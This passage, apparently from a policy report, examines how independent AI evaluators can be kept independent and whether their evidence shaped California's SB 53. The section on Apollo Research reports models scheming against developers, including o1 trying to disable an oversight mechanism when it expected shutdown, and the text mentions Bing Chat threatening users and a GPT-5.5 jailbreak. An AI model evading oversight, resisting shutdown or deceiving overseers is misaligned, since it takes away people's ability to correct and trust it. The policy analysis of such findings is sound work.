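The old system in Gujarat most resembles Anthropic's contract with Accenture, in which the company chooses and pays its evaluator. It is a poor guide to METR because METR takes no fees from companies. Neither the trial nor the review measured the influence of free model use, donors' shares or fear of losing access.

The drug review applies most directly to tests that companies run or commission. According to the review, a technically sound study can still favour its sponsor, so officials shouldn't treat a careful method as proof of independence. The direction of the bias may vary more in AI, though, because companies want high scores for usefulness and low ones for danger.

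Gujarat also had several advantages that AI oversight lacks:

- The law required audits, so a plant couldn't respond to a harsh auditor by ending them. Most evaluators of unreleased models still depend on an invitation.
- Inspectors could measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit. Evaluators can rerun a mathematics test or a jailbreak if the company keeps the same version of the model, but there is no instrument for checking a judgement that the risk of misalignment is "low".
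- There were hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the same job. AI has about five leading American developers and a small number of specialised evaluators. METR couldn't easily replace SecureBio on a test of biological risks.
- The regulator could punish plants, which gave them a reason to cut pollution once the reports became honest. An AI company can often ignore a bad evaluation.

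AI evaluators may also be more honest to begin with. False reports were routine in Gujarat, but critics of METR, Apollo and Transluce have produced no evidence of invented results. The reforms might therefore have less effect on AI evaluations.

### Choosing a remedy

Proposals to make evaluators more independent address different pressures.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
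| Pooled fund | Fear of losing one company's fee | Companies can stop contributing |
| Levy on developers | Dependence on voluntary funding | Needs legislation; government may favour some evaluators |
| Random assignment | Fear that a harsh report will cost future work | Few evaluators are qualified for each subject |
| Fixed terms | Fear of losing access partway through | The contract still has to end |
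| Right to publish | Company control of the text | Evaluators may still censor themselves |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a small pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, in 2023 with several philanthropists, including Tallinn and Schmidt. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, runs the fund, which makes grants to outside researchers. Its initial funding was only about 5% of what Anthropic now plans to invest in evaluation each year. A more credible fund would have an independent board and multi-year funding commitments.

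A levy would be more reliable. If five companies each paid $20 million a year, the $100 million could support 250 evaluators at $400,000 each, including overheads. Each company would pay a tenth of Anthropic's planned annual investment. The United States already charges listed companies a fee to fund the body that oversees financial auditors, and New York will charge large AI developers to fund its new oversight office. But the government would then decide which evaluators got the money, and recent events at CAISI show why it would need legal safeguards against political interference.

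In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) favour a market of licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. They say the necessary talent exists, but no system requires and rewards independent evaluation. They also expect insurers to use the verifiers' findings to price the risk of catastrophe, which would give companies a financial reason to do well in the evaluations. This is a good argument for creating demand for independent evaluation, but if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the market will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. The threat of losing a licence will deter dishonest verifiers only if somebody repeats enough of their tests to catch them.

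The regulator in such a market could also assign evaluators to companies at random. Since evaluators specialise, it would have to draw separately for each subject, perhaps from three qualified groups for cybersecurity and three for biology. A company could reject a group only for a stated reason, such as a security risk. OpenAI already screens Transluce's embedded staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If only one group is qualified in a subject, the regulator has no others to draw from, so the levy would first have to pay for training more.

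Companies could start giving evaluators fixed-term contracts now. Transluce will finish its six-week pilot just as it negotiates broader access to OpenAI for early 2027, which could discourage it from writing a critical report. A two-year contract that OpenAI could end only for a serious breach, such as a leak, would ease this pressure. The contract should eventually expire, because evaluators who share an office with a company for years may come to think like its staff. American law makes the lead partner on a company's financial audit step down after five years for a similar reason.

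A right to publish is the easiest remedy, and the companies already grant parts of it, subject to redaction. But it would do little about the unflattering claims an evaluator decides to leave out. Two small changes would help. Before a study began, evaluators could announce which companies had joined, so that none could withdraw unnoticed. They could also give their first draft and final version to an outside reviewer, who would check whether they had cut criticism more readily than praise.

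Regulators can also decide who counts as independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on this question. If the AI Office rejected any evaluator that had other significant business with the developer, a firm in Accenture's position could still advise Anthropic, but its tests wouldn't count as the outside evaluation that the EU's code of practice requires.

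## Does better independent evidence change policy?

Keeping evaluators independent is worthwhile only if officials act on the evaluators' findings. Officials may instead demand more proof than anyone can supply, or accept the evidence and decide on other grounds. People who call research capacity a bottleneck assume that officials would act on more independent evidence and that policy would improve as a result.

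### How much proof to demand

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that a California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report.

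*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. If governments wait for proof, the company that discloses least may face the least regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

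Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 researchers hadn't disclosed their ties to technology companies. Readers should have known about those ties, but the omission doesn't show that the argument was wrong. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, also co-led the California report, which recommended making companies disclose more.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

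A comparison of seven jurisdictions lists 15 process rules, including model registration, incident reports and independent risk assessments. By its count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place, while the UK and the US each had one, a government AI institute. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments.

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues reached much the same position. They counted simulations, historical cases and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as harms that had already occurred, and recommended policies that generate more evidence. The main remaining disagreement is over substantive rules, such as a power to block a model's release. Casper and colleagues don't say how much evidence those rules should require.

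The distinction between substantive and process rules exposes a weakness in Newsom's reasoning. SB 1047's main substantive rule would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill also contained process rules, including independent audits and whistleblower protections. The veto stopped both, although a lack of evidence about catastrophic harm was an argument against the ban but not against the audits.

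### An experiment with mayors

Officials sometimes act on research when someone presents it to them. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a convention in 2016. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session, where a presenter explained the results of rigorous trials of letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The other 937 received no invitation.

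Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders. The interviewers didn't know which mayors had been invited.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they may have been keener to collect taxes than those who stayed away. The researchers therefore compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, and found that an invitation raised the chance that a municipality used the letters by about 4 percentage points. They then scaled up this difference to estimate the effect of attending, which was about 10 points from a base of 32% (95% confidence interval: about zero to 21 points).

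In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues let 764 municipal officials bid for the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials were willing to pay for the results, and on average they moved their own estimates towards what the studies had found, though about a quarter didn't change their minds. They gave larger studies more weight, but less than statistical theory would justify. A Colombian study had almost 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, but on the researchers' measure officials gave it only 1.8 times the weight. AI policymakers could make the same mistake when a striking demonstration with a few participants competes with a careful study of many.

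Reminder letters are an easy policy for evidence to influence, and the researchers chose them partly because they are cheap, simple and not obviously controversial. A mayor can introduce them without a vote, they bring in money, and no industry lobbies against them. A law requiring AI audits would impose costs on wealthy companies and need the support of a legislature and a governor. The experiment also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well. It shows that a lack of information can keep officials from adopting a useful policy that hardly anyone opposes.

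### From the California report to SB 53

SB 53 is a harder test of whether evidence changes policy, because business groups opposed it and legislative records show which of the experts' ideas survived. Newsom commissioned the California report after vetoing SB 1047, and it was published in June 2025. The report endorsed no bill, but Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then revised SB 53 to "more closely align" with it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

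Bommasani and colleagues called third-party risk assessment essential. They wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and what they were free to disclose. They also supported a safe harbor and a system for sending flaw reports to everyone affected. They noted that extending whistleblower protections to contractors would improve accountability but cost companies more.

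*SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a draft that followed much of this advice. By September, legislators had removed several of those provisions "to address opposition concerns", according to a later analysis by the same committee.

| Subject in the California report | July draft | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party risk assessment | Annual audits from 2030 of whether developers follow their own safety protocols | No audits; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
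| Conditions of outside testing | Developers disclose testers' time, access, independence and limits on what they can reveal | Developers disclose only the extent of outside involvement |
| Safe harbor for researchers | None | None |
| Sharing reports of flaws | Public can report critical incidents to the state | Same, but no system for alerting other affected companies |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees whose work concerns critical safety risks |
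| Incident reports from developers | Include any theft of a model's weights | Include theft only if it leads to death or injury |

Two of these changes matter particularly for independent evaluators. The July draft limited developers' ability to use contracts to stop the firms that assess their catastrophic risks from taking concerns to the Attorney General. This could have helped an evaluator who found something alarming but had signed a confidentiality agreement. The draft would also have made it much easier to judge a company's statement that outsiders had tested its model, because readers would have known whether the testers had two days or two months.

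The committee chose 2030 as the start date for audits to give a young auditing industry time to grow, so a shortage of capacity affected the policy. Legislators then removed the audits altogether to satisfy opponents. More auditors might have justified an earlier date, but they wouldn't necessarily have saved the provision. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concludes that enforcement became more "trust" than "verify", because catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

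In a letter that the California Legislature reproduced in its September floor analysis, supporters told legislators that the bill implemented four main recommendations: published safety protocols, published test results, incident reports and whistleblower protections. They also said the requirements were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. Some of the experts' ideas became law, but mostly those that placed little burden on companies.

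### One finding's route into the law

Apollo Research's tests for deceptive behaviour show how a developer can use independent findings. In late 2024, Apollo reported on whether leading models would scheme against their developers. OpenAI drew on this work in its system card for o1, reporting that the model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests where it believed it was being monitored and would be shut down.

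Bommasani and colleagues cited the result alongside similar experiments and concluded that capable models may learn to deceive the people overseeing them. The Assembly committee quoted this conclusion to explain why developers should report on the risks of models they use internally. SB 53 now requires such reports. It also treats a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test, undermines the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk.

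Even here, the evidence didn't determine who would see developers' assessments of internal use. The July draft would have required developers to publish them. The final law instead lets developers send confidential summaries to the state, another change made to accommodate opponents.

The committee also drew on company evidence. Of its four recent examples of models trying to evade control or deceive people, two came from outside groups, Apollo and Palisade Research, and two from OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards. In a press release about the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office highlighted the companies' "own reporting" of worrying jumps in their models' abilities. If the companies had reported less, the case for regulating them would have been weaker.

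The committee also didn't demand especially strong proof. On biological weapons, it cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. It mentioned no comparison group using a search engine, although the California report had recommended judging AI by the risk it adds to existing technology. Casper and colleagues' fear that officials will demand too much evidence fits Newsom's veto better than this committee. The audits were dropped because of opposition, and the committee's account mentions no doubt about the evidence for them.

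### Lobbying, state competition and party politics

A rival explanation is that SB 53 would have looked much the same whatever the experts had found. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to SB 1047. The legislature's September list for the much narrower SB 53 has eight opponents and 48 supporters, and Anthropic also backed the bill. Legislators still made concessions to the eight, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* sums up this view in its title.

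Legislators also knew that Newsom had vetoed the last bill and had personally asked three experts to lead the report. Following the report was a sensible way to get his signature, even for a legislator who never looked at its evidence. The report may have influenced the law mainly by showing legislators what Newsom would accept.

Party politics explains less in this case. The state Senate passed an earlier version 37–0, and the Assembly passed the final bill 45–7. The Senate voted in May, before the final report came out, so it can't have been responding to that report's conclusions, although a draft had been public since March.

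States also influence one another. New York dropped its audit requirement as it brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. Bommasani and colleagues had encouraged states to harmonise their rules so that developers wouldn't face many different sets of requirements. But when states harmonise, a concession to opponents in one state can spread to another without any new evidence about audits.

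The federal government restricted or delayed leading models in 2026 with little input from its own testers, so those decisions fit the political explanation better than SB 53 does. In Britain, the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was a strong finding, but it did not lead to a rule change, although it did lead to a change in the product.

Good evidence can also be slow to change policy. The California report gives the example of the modern seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959. The US government didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968, after years of fact-finding and opposition from carmakers. A similar delay would matter more for AI, since the models a study examined would be long out of date by the time policy changed.

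### Telling the explanations apart

The history of SB 53 can't separate these explanations, because the California report gave legislators evidence and a signal from the governor at the same time. A better test would compare many provisions from many bills. Researchers would rate how strong the evidence for each provision is and how much it burdens organised opponents, without knowing whether it became law. If evidence decides outcomes, well-supported provisions should survive even when they burden opponents heavily. If lobbying decides, the provisions that survive should be those that burden opponents least, whether or not the evidence for them is good. The pattern in California looks more like the result of lobbying, but one law has too few provisions to prove it.

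An experiment could test the effect of evidence more directly. The United States has over 7,000 state legislators. Researchers could randomly divide some of them into four groups:

- One group receives no briefing.
- Another hears an independent finding, such as the British jailbreak, with a recommendation for incident reporting, which companies mostly accept.
- A third hears the same finding with a recommendation for compulsory audits, which they resist.
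- The last group receives the recommendation for audits without the finding.

The researchers would then record who co-sponsored bills of each kind. If 10% of legislators would co-sponsor a bill without a briefing and 14% would after one, each group would need about 1,000 legislators for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the finding increased support for incident reporting but not for audits, politics would be a tighter constraint than a lack of evidence. If it increased support for audits more than the recommendation alone did, better evidence would be worth producing even on contested questions.

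California will soon provide a smaller test. From 1 January 2027, the state's technology department must review recent evidence each year and recommend whether to change which models and developers SB 53 covers. The legislature will then decide whether to act on its advice. If the department recommends covering more developers and legislators agree despite the companies' objections, that would be stronger evidence of influence than anything in the passage of SB 53. If they adopt only the changes that companies accept, the political explanation will look more plausible.
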